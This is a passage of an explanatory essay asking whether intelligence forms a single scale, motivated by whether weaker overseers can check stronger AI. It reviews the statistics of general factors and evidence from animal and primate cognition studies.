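# Is Intelligence a Single Scale, and Can Weaker Overseers Check Stronger AI?

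## What does it mean to put minds on a single scale?

People commonly treat intelligence as a quantity that one mind can have more of than another. On that view, a mouse, a chimpanzee and a human stand in order along a line, and people discussing artificial intelligence (AI) extend the line past humans to machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, have used such a scale in writing about superhuman AI. The single-scale view is that one line can order minds without losing much information.

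An overseer is a person or AI model that judges another system's work and can approve, correct or stop it. Some people infer from the single scale that an overseer that ranks below a system will be unable to tell that system's good work from its bad work. They argue that just as a chimpanzee cannot audit a human's accounts, a human will not be able to check a machine that is as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees.

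Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether humans have a general mental ability, and comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have taken the same question to animals. Their concepts help to take the picture apart, because it combines four separate claims:

- Any two minds have a ranking: one is above the other, or they tie.
- Abilities rise and fall together, so that a mind that is good at one task tends to be good at others.
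- A single underlying capacity causes abilities to rise and fall together.
- The higher mind is at least as good as the lower one at every task, and better at some. The term for this relation is dominance.

The conclusion that weaker overseers cannot check stronger AI requires something close to dominance, where the AI is at least as good as the overseer at every task, because an overseer that is worse on average may still be better at the task it is checking. Even dominance would not prove the conclusion, since checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Most of the evidence psychologists have collected concerns the much weaker claim that abilities are correlated.

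### Ranking without dominance

Suppose three systems take tests in arithmetic, reading and navigation, each marked out of 100. The last three columns show each system's average under different weights. When navigation gets extra weight, arithmetic and reading split the rest equally.

| System | Arithmetic | Reading | Navigation | Equal weights | Half the weight on navigation | Four-fifths on navigation |
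|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 32 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 45 | 55 | 52.5 | 48 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 37.5 | 33 |

With equal weights, the order is A, B, C. Giving navigation half the weight puts B ahead of A, and giving it four-fifths puts A last. B stays above C in each case because it beats C on all three tests. When one system dominates another in this way, no choice of positive weights can reverse their order. If each system leads on at least one test, enough weight on a test where one leads will put that system ahead.

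Any set of weights produces a ranking, whether or not the systems differ in anything worth calling general intelligence. The average discards the ability profile, which is a system's separate level on each task. For example, C has the lowest average under equal weights but is a better navigator than A.

Scores on different tasks may also not share a unit. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, ask why 0.75 on one task should be treated as equivalent to 0.75 on another. In their example, two agents both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first scores above zero on every task and the second scores zero on two, so the first looks more general. Sorting the individual questions by difficulty changes that impression. The second agent reliably solves easy questions and drops off sharply on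 harder ones, while the first misses questions at every level of difficulty and gets everything in one subject area wrong.

Averages are still useful when one system is far enough ahead, because most sensible weights will then rank it first. But sensible weights sometimes disagree, as in a video-game competition for AI programs, cited by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, where different algorithms did best on different games. The psychologists Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch make the same point about animals: "a smart elephant makes a lousy bat." Their commentary was published with *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), which reviews the evidence for general intelligence in animals.

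### Correlation and the general factor

An average of different abilities would lose little information if those abilities rose and fell together. The usual measure of this is correlation, which describes how closely two sets of scores move together across a group of test-takers, on a scale from −1 to +1. At +1, a person's score on one test determines their score on the other, and higher scores go with higher scores. At 0, high scorers on one test don't tend to score either high or low on the other. Negative values mean that high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other.

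A set of tests shows a positive manifold when every pair of tests in it correlates positively. Human test scores regularly show one, and Burkart and colleagues count this among the most replicated findings in the study of individual differences. The correlations need only be above zero, so the term covers very weak patterns as well as very strong ones.

The general factor is the statistical variable that best summarises what a set of correlated test scores share, and it gives a way to measure how strongly they are correlated. Its simplest version is the first principal component. To compute it, a researcher first rescales each of the k tests to have an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, so the total variance is k. The researcher then forms a weighted sum of the tests, choosing the weights that make the variance of the sum as large as possible while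 their squares add up to 1. Dividing that variance by k gives the share of the total variance that the first component accounts for.

The share has a simple formula when every pair of tests correlates at the same positive value r. No test then differs from any other, so the best weights are equal, and each must be 1/√k. The plain sum of the tests has variance k + k(k − 1)r: one unit for each test, plus r for each ordered pair of different tests. Weighting each test by 1/√k divides this by k and leaves 1 + (k − 1)r. Dividing by the total variance gives

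share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, their first principal component explains (1 + 4.5)/10, or 55%, of the variance. Ten uncorrelated tests still give 10%, because there are ten of them. For tests that all correlate at r, the share approaches r as the number of tests grows. A percentage of variance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tests were used.

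Among humans, a single scale carries a good deal of information. The first component of a human test battery typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applies the same statistics to AI models. For ten tests, that share implies a typical correlation between tests of about 0.33 to 0.56. Krakauer also notes that batteries built independently of one another yield general factors that correlate above 0.95, and Burkart and colleagues report that the general factor predicts school and job outcomes better than specific abilities do on their own.

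A general factor produces surprisingly little dominance, where one person scores higher than another on every test. Suppose scores on the ten tests that correlate at 0.5 are bell-shaped, and we compare two people picked at random. The gaps between their scores behave like ten independent random numbers, each minus the same eleventh number. The first person leads on all ten tests only if the eleventh number is the smallest of the eleven, and trails on all ten only if it is the largest. Each has a 1 in 11 chance, so one person dominates the other in about 18% of pairs. In the other 82%, each person is better at something. With a hundred tests, dominance drops to 2% of pairs, although the general factor still accounts for about half the variance. Dominance would be more common between minds much further apart than two random people, but how common depends on the size of the gap, which the general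 factor does not measure.

### One factor, several possible causes

A large general factor is also weak evidence for a single underlying capacity. In the statistics lecture notes *Factor Models*, Shalizi (2016) distinguishes principal components from factor models, which look similar on paper. Principal components summarise the data algebraically, with no claim about where the data came from. A factor model adds the claim that hidden variables produced the scores.

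In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that schoolchildren's marks in different subjects all correlated because each subject depended on one general ability, g, plus something specific to the subject. If that is right, the correlation between subjects i and j is wᵢwⱼ, where each w is how strongly that subject depends on g. For any four subjects i, j, k and l, the correlation of i with j times that of k with l must then equal the correlation of i with l times that of k with j, because both products contain the same four w's. The marks fitted this pattern fairly well, apart from music, and Spearman concluded that a single general factor must exist. Shalizi calls this inference logically fallacious, because the pattern can arise without a single common cause. Larger sets of tests later failed to fit the pattern, so psychologists added factors for narrower groups of abilities.

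Godfrey Thomson offered a rival account in 1916. He supposed that the mind contains many small independent elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If every test draws a random half of the bonds, and all bonds matter equally, any two tests share about half of the bonds they use and correlate at about 0.5. Ten such tests would produce the 55% general factor of the earlier example without any general ability.

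*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three objections to the sampling account from the earlier literature. First, some very narrow tests depend strongly on the general factor, although the sampling account predicts this mainly for complex tests. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, although it should affect several if abilities share overlapping bonds. A further weakness is that Thomson never said what the bonds were.

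Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, mutualism, in which abilities help one another to grow. Better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, for example, and good strategies make memory more efficient. They adapted the equations that biologists use for interacting species:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one mental process, aᵢ is its speed of growth, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly process j helps it. Growth stops when xᵢ equals Kᵢ plus the sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ over the other processes, so each process ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

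They then simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each, under three sets of assumptions. With unrelated limits and no mutual help, the correlations were near zero and no factor appeared. With limits that correlated at 0.5 and no mutual help, which amounts to Spearman's hypothesis, one strong factor appeared. With unrelated limits and a small amount of mutual help (every M set to 0.05), the correlations were again close to 0.5 and a single factor again fitted the data well. This held even when about 5% of the interactions were harmful instead of helpful. A researcher who saw only the test scores would have found it very hard to tell the second and third populations apart.

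In the mutualism simulation, people can reach the same total for different reasons. One may have exceptionally high limits for memory, another may have them for language, and a third may have no low limits. The model also fits an old finding that children's test results in their first three years barely predict their results at 18, because in the model the level at which growth stops does not depend on where it started. However, the simulation shows only what could happen, and its values of M were arbitrary.

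In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which revives the idea of overlapping samples and specifies what the samples contain. According to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, a test question calls on several processes of executive attention (holding a goal in mind, ignoring distractions) and several that are specific to its subject, such as spatial ones. No single process is involved in every question. Strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but not for a lapse of attention, because the model multiplies the chances of success in each domain. A person with a 90% chance on the spatial part and a 50% chance on the attention part solves the question 45% of the time. Attention therefore limits performance on many different tests, which makes their scores correlate. On this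 account, g results from test performance rather than causing it, and in *What Is IQ?* Kovacs and Conway redefine IQ as a summary that emerges from that performance. Conway and colleagues admit that the theory has not settled which processes executive attention includes.

Nobody has settled which of these explanations is right for humans. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that factors such as processing speed and brain size play a major role in intelligence, but note that psychologists have not agreed on any one of them as the cause of g. The question matters more when we compare humans with other kinds of minds. If human abilities correlate because they help each other develop during childhood, or because they all depend on a human attention bottleneck, that gives us little reason to expect the same correlations in a system with a different history and design.

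### Differences within a species and between species

Comparative psychologists distinguish two general factors. Burkart and colleagues use g for the one found among individuals of one species and G for the one found among species averages. To study g, researchers might give a set of tests to a hundred chimpanzees. To study G, they would take average results for many species and check whether the species that do well on one kind of task also do well on others.

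Either G or g can appear without the other. Suppose minds consist of specialised abilities that can evolve independently, and that one species has a single such ability, a second has that one plus another, a third has those two plus one more, and so on. Species averages would then correlate positively and yield G. But if individuals within each species varied on each ability separately, there would be no g. Burkart and colleagues regard this as possible in principle, but think that G without g more often reflects animal studies too small to detect g. Conversely, g can appear without G when the species compared are close in general ability and their specialisations hide the small difference between them.

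G and g also need not have the same cause. Arden and Zietsch point out in their commentary that random mutations are usually harmful, and that a mutation affecting several abilities will tend to lower all of them. This would create g in most species, including those without general-purpose intelligence. It could not create G, which might come from differences in brain size or in the quality of nerve connections. Banerjee and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, also warn that correlations across primate species might have spurious sources, and argue that researchers need detailed studies within a species before reading G as a larger version of human g.

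Neither factor is enough to compare two particular minds. Both describe how scores vary across a population, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress that they are properties of the sample, not of any individual in it. A factor extracted from human scores weights the tests according to how humans differ, and one extracted from mouse scores may weight them differently, so a high score on one can't be converted into a position on the other. An AI system has no natural population, and the result depends on which other systems are included.

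With only two test-takers, and ties aside, any two tests correlate at exactly +1 if the same test-taker leads on both, or −1 if each leads on one. A positive manifold between an overseer and the system it checks would therefore mean that one dominates the other, scoring higher on every test. Finding out whether one does requires comparing their abilities task by task.

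## Do animals of one species differ in a general ability?

Researchers look for a general ability in animals much as psychologists look for one in people. They give the same individuals a test battery, a set of tasks meant to draw on different abilities, and check whether animals that do well on one task also tend to do well on the others. One task might measure how quickly an animal learns which of two colours marks food. In another, called reversal learning, the researcher swaps the colours and measures how quickly the animal adjusts. A third might test whether the animal remembers a hiding place a day later. They then correlate the scores and extract a general factor, in this case g, the factor found among individuals of one species.

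Test batteries for animals are short because testing is slow. Human IQ tests typically contain 11–17 measures, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024). The pigeons in that study took an average of 84 days to complete four tasks, not counting preliminary training.

### What the batteries found

The largest body of evidence comes from mice. In several experiments, Matzel and colleagues gave laboratory mice five tasks that involve different kinds of learning. Scores on the five tasks correlated positively with one another, and Flaim and Blaisdell report that the first factor accounted for 38–43% of the variance. Mice that did well on these tasks also tended to do well on separate tests of working memory, as people with high g do.

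Not every mouse study finds a general ability. Locurto and colleagues tested 60 mice on six cognitive measures, which split into three pairs, each with its own component. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) cites this result and adds that most tasks in test batteries for mice may depend on spatial ability. If so, a mouse with good spatial ability could do well on those tasks without being good at anything else.

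*General Intelligence in Another Primate* tested 22 cotton-top tamarins (small South American monkeys) on a broader battery of 11 tasks. Every task correlated positively with the general factor, but the correlations were low, ranging from 0.25 for grabbing a swinging raisin to 0.54 for a task in which the experimenter puts food behind one screen five times and then behind another. Squaring these correlations gives the share of each task's variance that the factor explains, which averages about 13%. The monkeys' general scores correctly predicted which of two monkeys would do better on a given task in 64.5% of comparisons, excluding ties. Only 2.4% of simulations with random scores were more accurate.

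Dogs gave a clearer result. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, tested 129 dogs and kept five scores, after dropping measures that were unreliable or only weakly related to the common factor. Three scores concerned finding and getting at food without human help, and two concerned learning what earns a reward. The general factor explained 30.0% of the variance, or 28.1% after adjusting for age. The researchers then compared three models on data from 72 dogs that took the battery again. A model with two narrower abilities and a general factor above them fitted better than a model with only a general factor or one with two unrelated abilities. The best-fitting model resembles the usual model of human abilities. But with only two narrower abilities, a general factor above them is equivalent to a correlation between them,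 which was 0.47.

The general factor often weakens when a battery includes a different kind of task. Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on learning pairs of pictures, reversal learning, remembering a colour for a few seconds, and reaction time, measured by how quickly they pecked a lit circle. The memory task produced two scores, so there were five in all. They gave two components of similar size, explaining 36% and 32% of the variance, and neither had positive weights on every score. Without the reaction-time task, all four remaining scores had positive weights on a first component that explained 44–45% of the variance, though the weight for the picture task was 0.25 or less. One reason to leave out the reaction-time task was that the apparatus could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. But researchers who can drop a task that does not fit will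 find general factors more often.

Studies of wild Western Australian magpies found a similar pattern. In an earlier study, a single component explained 64.6% of the variance in four tasks about objects and places. Blackburn and colleagues combined three such tasks with a social one, in which a bird watched an experimenter hide food in one of eight wells. Among the 36 birds that completed all four tasks, the first component explained 41.4% of the variance. The social task correlated at only 0.29 with that component, but at 0.90 with a second one. None of the six correlations between tasks was statistically significant. The researchers took this as tentative support for two separate domains, but with only one social task, they could not tell whether it differed from the others because it was social.

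Herrmann and colleagues (2010) gave chimpanzees and children a battery of physical and social tasks. According to the summary in *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012), one factor was not enough to account for the chimpanzees' scores. The chimpanzees' abilities split into two groups, one spatial and the other combining quantities, causes and communication. The children's abilities split into spatial, physical and social groups. A battery given to song sparrows also produced two factors, but Flaim and Blaisdell suspect that unreliable scores were the cause.

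The clearest negative result comes from cleaner fish, which eat parasites off other fish. Aellen, Burkart and Bshary tested wild-caught females on reversal learning, reaching food by a detour, and choosing the larger of two quantities. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf reanalysed the data from 69 fish in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?* (2023). The three components from the original analysis explained 38.5%, 32.8% and 28.7% of the variance, close to the 33.3% each that three completely unrelated tests would give.

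### How much does a 30% factor show?

Researchers often call a factor g if it has positive weights on every task and explains more than 30% of the variance, according to *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (Rochais, Schradin and Pillay, 2023). The 30% threshold is low for a short battery. By the formula given earlier for the first component's share, even three unrelated tests exceed it. Small samples raise the share further because the method fits the weights to chance patterns in the sample.

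In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2019) gave 111 pheasants four colour-learning tasks. The correlations between tasks averaged only 0.13, and one was slightly negative. From that average, the formula predicts that the first component should explain about 35% of the variance, close to the 36% they reported.

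The table below extends this reasoning to the other batteries. The last column gives the highest average correlation between tests that is consistent with the size of the first component. The true average may be lower, because the weights are chosen to make the component as large as possible. The figure for dogs is higher than the 30.0% above because principal components also include variance that the tests do not share.

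| Species | Animals | Scores | First component | Share if scores were unrelated | Average correlation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | several samples | 5 | 38–43% | 20% | 0.23–0.29 |
| Dogs | 129 | 5 | 43% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Pigeons, all tasks | 22 | 5 | 36% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Pigeons, no reaction time | 22 | 4 | 44–45% | 25% | 0.25–0.27 |
| Magpies | 36 | 4 | 41% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Pheasants | 111 | 4 | 36% | 25% | 0.15 |
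| Cleaner fish | 69 | 3 | 38.5% | 33% | 0.08 |

The first component explains about 38% of the variance in both cleaner fish and mice, but the correlation between tests could be at most 0.08 in the fish and about 0.23 in the mice.

Averaging the correlations themselves is therefore more informative. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) did this in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, a meta-analysis that combined the results of many studies. Across 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures, the mean was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.087 to 0.287. The researchers concluded that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak, and argued that extracting factors carelessly can produce spurious results.

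If six tests all correlate at 0.185, their first component explains (1 + 5 × 0.185)/6, or about 32%, of the variance. The ends of the confidence interval give 24% and 41%. A typical six-test battery can exceed the 30% threshold even though its tests have very little in common. If scores follow a bell curve, an animal in the top half on one test has a 56% chance of being in the top half on another, compared with 50% if the tests were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.5, within the human range, the chance is 67%. A single score for each animal would discard most of what the separate tests measure.

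Woodley of Menie and colleagues read much the same data as support for g. They averaged the variance explained by the first factor in 11 of the species that Poirier's team had covered, after removing studies that reused the same animals and adding a study of guppies. The average was about 30% over 1,595 animals, more than 70% of them mice. But seven tests that correlate with each other at 0.185 also give a first component that explains 30% of the variance, so this figure doesn't contradict the weak average correlation. The list even includes song sparrows, at 38.5%. Any set of tests has a first factor, and its size alone doesn't show whether a second is needed.

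They also argued that the cleaner fish might have a general factor after all. They averaged each fish's scores, without fitting weights, and correlated each test with that average. All the correlations were positive, and the average explained 29.9% of the variance with three tests and 19.3% with a fourth added. They urged caution because the average explained less variance than a single test contributes. A more basic problem is that each test is part of the average, so it will usually correlate positively with the average even if the tests are unrelated. For k unrelated tests, that correlation is 1/√k and the average explains 1/k of the variance, which is 33% for three tests and 25% for four. The cleaner fish results are below both figures. The published correlations imply that the tests correlate with one another at about −0.05 on average with three tests and −0.08 with four, so they are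 no evidence of a general factor.

A later reanalysis of different data makes a stronger case. *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2024) uses data collected by Finke and colleagues to test a law that Christopher Chabris proposed in 2007, which holds that cognitive measures tend to correlate positively in any species with a structured nervous system. One group of bees learned from colours and another from smells. Both groups had to learn which stimulus brought sugar, adjust when the reward switched, and then learn that two stimuli were each rewarded alone but not together. A single factor explained 46.8% of the variance in the first group and 52.3% in the second. These figures include only variance that the tests share, so the short battery does not inflate them in the way described above. The correlations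 implied by the factor average 0.40 or more.

These values are high for animals, but they come from only about 29 and 21 bees. In the smell group, scores on the first task correlated with the factor at 0.997, so the "general" factor was nearly the same as the score on that task. The researchers call independent replication crucial.

### Could unreliable tests hide a stronger correlation?

Woodley of Menie and colleagues object that low correlations may come from poor measurement. If a bird's score depends partly on whether something startled it that morning, two tests will correlate less than the abilities behind them do. Psychologists correct for this with a standard formula:

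corrected correlation = r / √(R₁R₂)

Here r is the observed correlation between two tests, and R₁ and R₂ are their reliabilities, meaning how consistently each test ranks the same individuals when repeated. A reliability of 1 means no random error. If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.185 is corrected to 0.185/0.5 = 0.37, which would be near the lower end of the human range.

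Measurements of animals can be even less consistent. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, 2018) combined 44 studies of 25 species in which animals repeated the same task at different times or took different tasks meant to measure the same ability. Average repeatability ranged from 0.15 to 0.28. With reliabilities of 0.28, the corrected correlation is 0.66, which is higher than is typical between human tests. With reliabilities of 0.15, it is 1.23, which is impossible because correlations cannot exceed 1.

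An impossible result means that the formula's inputs are incompatible. The correction requires the reliability of the particular scores used in each correlation. The repeatability studies did not use the same tasks and animals as the 555 correlations, and a battery score that combines many trials can be much more reliable than a single performance. Repeatability across different tasks is also the wrong input, because it already depends on how far abilities carry over from one task to another.

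Correcting for unreliability also widens the confidence interval. With reliabilities of 0.5, the interval from the meta-analysis becomes 0.17 to 0.57, even if we treat the reliabilities as exact. The formula also assumes that random errors on the two tests are independent. If a hungry animal tries harder on both tests, the observed correlation includes an effect of hunger, which the correction then magnifies.

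Some studies measured reliability directly. In the pigeons, reliability was 0.945 for reaction time and 0.822 for reversal learning. The two measures correlated at 0.29 at the end of training, and correcting for unreliability raises this only to 0.33. The dog researchers kept scores with reliabilities above 0.5, so the same correction could raise their average correlation of at most 0.29 to somewhere below 0.57. Prentice and colleagues tested 80 guppies on three learning tasks, using a statistical model designed to separate lasting differences between the fish from other influences on their scores. Their general factor explained 57% of the variance, well above the 33% expected if the tests were unrelated.

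Two of the pheasants' tasks were the same except that one used green and blue and the other yellow and pink. The correlation between the birds' learning speeds on the two tasks was only 0.06. Either the measurements were very noisy or the particular colours mattered more than any lasting difference in learning ability. Noise probably hides part of the correlation between animal abilities, but the evidence does not show how much. The lower figure, uncorrected for noise, is the relevant one for predicting how an animal will do on its next test.

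### Motivation, boldness and similar tasks

Other flaws in a test battery can make abilities look more general than they are. All the pigeon tasks used the same touchscreen chamber and grain reward, and Flaim and Blaisdell acknowledge that scores could have correlated because some birds were more motivated to eat or better at pecking screens. They recommend varying both the rewards and the equipment.

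The pheasant experiment shows that a test battery can produce a factor narrower than general intelligence. All four tasks required birds to learn which colour marked a mealworm, and van Horik and colleagues called their factor "a", for associative learning, instead of g. It explained 36% of the variance, which is within the range reported for batteries meant to test varied abilities. The researchers controlled for several alternative explanations. The birds were the same age and had the same upbringing, and neither sex nor body condition predicted performance. But the researchers counted only birds that took part in every trial, which could have selected for a certain temperament, and they could not fully rule out differences in appetite for mealworms.

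Temperament may matter in dogs too. Bognár and colleagues found that the general factor correlated at about 0.47 with how active a dog was in an unfamiliar room, and at 0.46 with its preference for new toys. Dogs whose owners described them as more trained or more excitable also scored higher. Lively dogs may score higher because they try more things during tests. Curiosity may also help a dog learn, in which case statistically controlling for curiosity would remove part of the ability being measured. In magpies, however, Blackburn and colleagues found that body mass, time spent foraging and hesitation before approaching a task did not predict performance on any test.

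For these reasons, Burkart and colleagues argue that researchers who find a g factor in animals must also check whether it behaves like general intelligence outside the test battery. The link with working memory in mice is one such check. The dog study included another, in which 59 of the dogs later learned on which side of the experimenter a plate would contain food. Dogs with higher general scores needed fewer trials (a correlation of −0.42).

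A harder test of g is whether it predicts survival in the wild. Rochais and colleagues tested 143 free-living striped mice in a South African semi-desert and recorded which survived the dry season. Mice that were better at solving problems and at holding back unhelpful responses (inhibitory control) were more likely to survive, but mice with higher composite scores for general intelligence were not.

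Even a well-validated g could consist of different abilities in different species. Simple associative learning, such as learning which cue brings food, contributes to g in mice and birds. An early study of children found no relation between IQ and learning which picture brought a reward, and later studies found a relation only with harder tasks, such as memorising arbitrary pairs of words. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that simple associative tasks may be hard for an animal that has never met anything like them. A pigeon may therefore score high on g because it is quick at a kind of learning in which people barely differ.

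## Can animal species be ranked by general intelligence?

Weak correlations among individuals do not settle how species compare, because G, the general factor among species averages, can appear without g, the general factor among individuals. The search for G grew out of a much older habit of ranking animals.

### The ladder and the tree

The *scala naturae*, or chain of being, goes back to Aristotle and arranges living things in one ascending series. In *Scala naturae* (1969), William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell complained that comparative psychologists were still relying on it more than a century after Darwin. One psychologist they criticized was M. E. Bitterman, who had compared goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys on two kinds of learning problem and classed their performance as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles were ratlike on spatial problems and fishlike on visual ones. Bitterman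 described such results as what happens when "we ascend the phyletic scale".

Hodos and Campbell replied that no such scale exists. Evolution produces a branching tree, and every living species sits at the tip of a branch. Rats did not descend from goldfish, and humans did not descend from chimpanzees. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about 6 million years ago, and both have kept evolving since. Arranging living species in a row therefore does not show the stages by which intelligence evolved.

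This argument refutes the ladder as an account of evolutionary history, but it leaves open whether some species are more intelligent than others. Zoologists can rank mammals by weight without supposing that elephants descend from horses. The psychologist Euan Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, accepted the criticism but described a case in which it would still make sense to talk of stages. If every lineage had to add the same mental mechanisms in the same order, a species with more of them would be further along, whatever its ancestry. If two species reached their abilities by different routes, "more intelligent" could mean only that one solves a wider range of problems. Gary Greenberg went further and argued that a modified chain of being, with levels of increasing complexity, is still useful to comparative psychologists.

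### Are all animals except humans equally intelligent?

Macphail reviewed the experimental literature in 1982 and concluded that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, and that psychologists should adopt the null hypothesis that no difference exists until someone disproved it. On this view, fish, pigeons and chimpanzees are equally intelligent, and humans are more intelligent only because they can acquire language.

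The argument depends on what psychologists call contextual variables. An animal may fail a test because it isn't hungry enough, can't see the stimulus well or has wings when the task requires hands. Nobody can equalise hunger between a goldfish and a rat, but a researcher can test the goldfish at many levels of hunger. If it fails at all of them, hunger is probably not the reason. Bitterman had proposed this method, called systematic variation, but researchers rarely used it because it means running the same experiment many times.

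One of Bitterman's own findings illustrates the problem. Rats that run down an alley for 256 food pellets slow abruptly when the reward drops to 16, and end up slower than rats that have only ever received 16. Goldfish that swam for 40 worms did not slow at all when the reward fell to four. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations, and can therefore be disappointed, while fish merely link a stimulus to a response. But he later trained goldfish on coloured targets with lines across them and found that they had learned which colour went with which line, the kind of link between two stimuli that fish supposedly could not form. Rats in a runway, meanwhile, show no such drop in speed when the reward changes from a strong sugar solution to a weak one.

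In one study, pigeons did much worse than rats in a maze where the animal must remember which arms it has already visited. Macphail suspected that the procedure was responsible. Roberts and Van Veldhuizen then made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the rats in the earlier study.

Macphail was right that one failure proves little, but failing to prove differences between species does not show that they are equally intelligent. Small samples and noisy tests will often miss real differences, and a sceptic can always suggest another contextual variable to explain a failure. Macphail did say that a series of failures that persists as the conditions vary would count as disproof. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue that research on birds now shows that species differ in intelligence and that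 some animal problem-solving goes beyond learned associations.

The null hypothesis is also narrower than it sounds, because two species can be equally intelligent in Macphail's sense and still have very different abilities. Macphail discussed a songbird and another bird that perform equally on every laboratory problem, although only the songbird can learn songs. Macphail would call them equally intelligent, because song learning evidently doesn't help with other problems.

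### Evidence for a ranking among primates

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, tried to get round contextual variables by pooling many experiments. They covered 24 genera of non-human primates (a genus is a group of closely related species, such as the macaques) and nine kinds of problem, including detours, tool use, reversal learning and remembering where food is. Within each of 30 experimental procedures, they ranked the genera that had taken part. They then fitted a model in which the performance of genus i in procedure j is

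Zᵢⱼ = θᵢ + ηᵢ,g(j) + εᵢⱼ

θᵢ is the general ability of the genus, η is its particular strength or weakness on g(j), the kind of problem the procedure tests, and ε is error. If primates were specialists, the η terms would be large. A genus might do well on every detour problem and badly on every test of tool use, for example.

None of the η terms differed reliably from zero, but general ability (θ) varied significantly between genera, and great apes ranked above every other group. Ordering the genera by θ alone matched 194 of the 229 pairwise rankings in the data (84.7%), and adding the η terms did not raise that percentage.

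An awkward apparatus might handicap a genus in one experiment. Macaques, for example, beat all three genera of great apes in a procedure that placed the objects inside Plexiglas bins, which later research found highly distracting for some species. Such handicaps are unlikely to affect the same genus across nine kinds of problem, but pooling the results might not remove a bias common to all the experiments. Every problem relied on vision, which may have disadvantaged lemurs, and none was social.

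The 84.7% figure also overstates the support for the ranking, because Deaner and colleagues estimated the order from the same results they checked it against. At least one genus appeared in only a single procedure, so no other result could contradict its place. When two genera each did better on a different measure, the researchers generally recorded a tie if they could not sensibly combine the measures. This hides some of the reversals that specialised abilities would produce.

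In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011), Reader, Hager and Laland compared primate species using published reports of behaviour instead of laboratory tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles for examples of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food, and took counts of tactical deception from an existing compilation. They adjusted the counts for how much researchers had studied each species. Across 62 species, correlations between the five measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and averaged 0.60. The average for individuals of the same species was 0.185 in the meta-analysis by Poirier and colleagues. The first component explained 65% of the variance in the primate species data.

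Related species don't provide independent evidence, though. If the ancestor of all great apes became both a better tool user and a better social learner, every living great ape would inherit both traits, and one evolutionary event would look like several. Reader and colleagues corrected for this by analysing the differences that arose between related branches of the evolutionary tree. The first component then explained 53% of the variance, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.4.

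Counts of reports depend on what primatologists notice and publish, and a researcher may be readier to see deception in a chimpanzee than in a lemur. But the result held when Reader and colleagues left out the great apes. The scores also predicted primates' places in Deaner and colleagues' laboratory rankings (a correlation of about 0.6). *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild* (2010) defends such counts for birds as well as primates, and argues that the correlations between them suggest general processes are common in the evolution of intelligence. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, reached a similar conclusion from data on 69 primate species.

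The ranking by Reader and colleagues looks little like the chain of being. Apes scored highest on average, but Old World monkeys did not score significantly higher than New World monkeys or lemurs and their kin, even though Old World monkeys are more closely related to humans. High scores seem to have evolved separately at least four times, in apes, baboons, macaques and the South American capuchins. Deaner and colleagues also reject a return to the idea of a progression leading to humans.

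### Evidence for specialisation

*A Modular Mind?* gives a different picture. Amici and colleagues analysed results from 99 individuals of seven species: chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. The 17 tasks fell into four domains. Inhibition tasks required an animal to hold back an obvious but wrong response, such as reaching straight for food behind a transparent panel. Memory tasks required it to find food after a delay of 30 seconds or 30 minutes. In transposition tasks, it had to keep track of food under a cup while the experimenter moved the cups. In support tasks, it had to pull the cloth or string that would bring the food closer.

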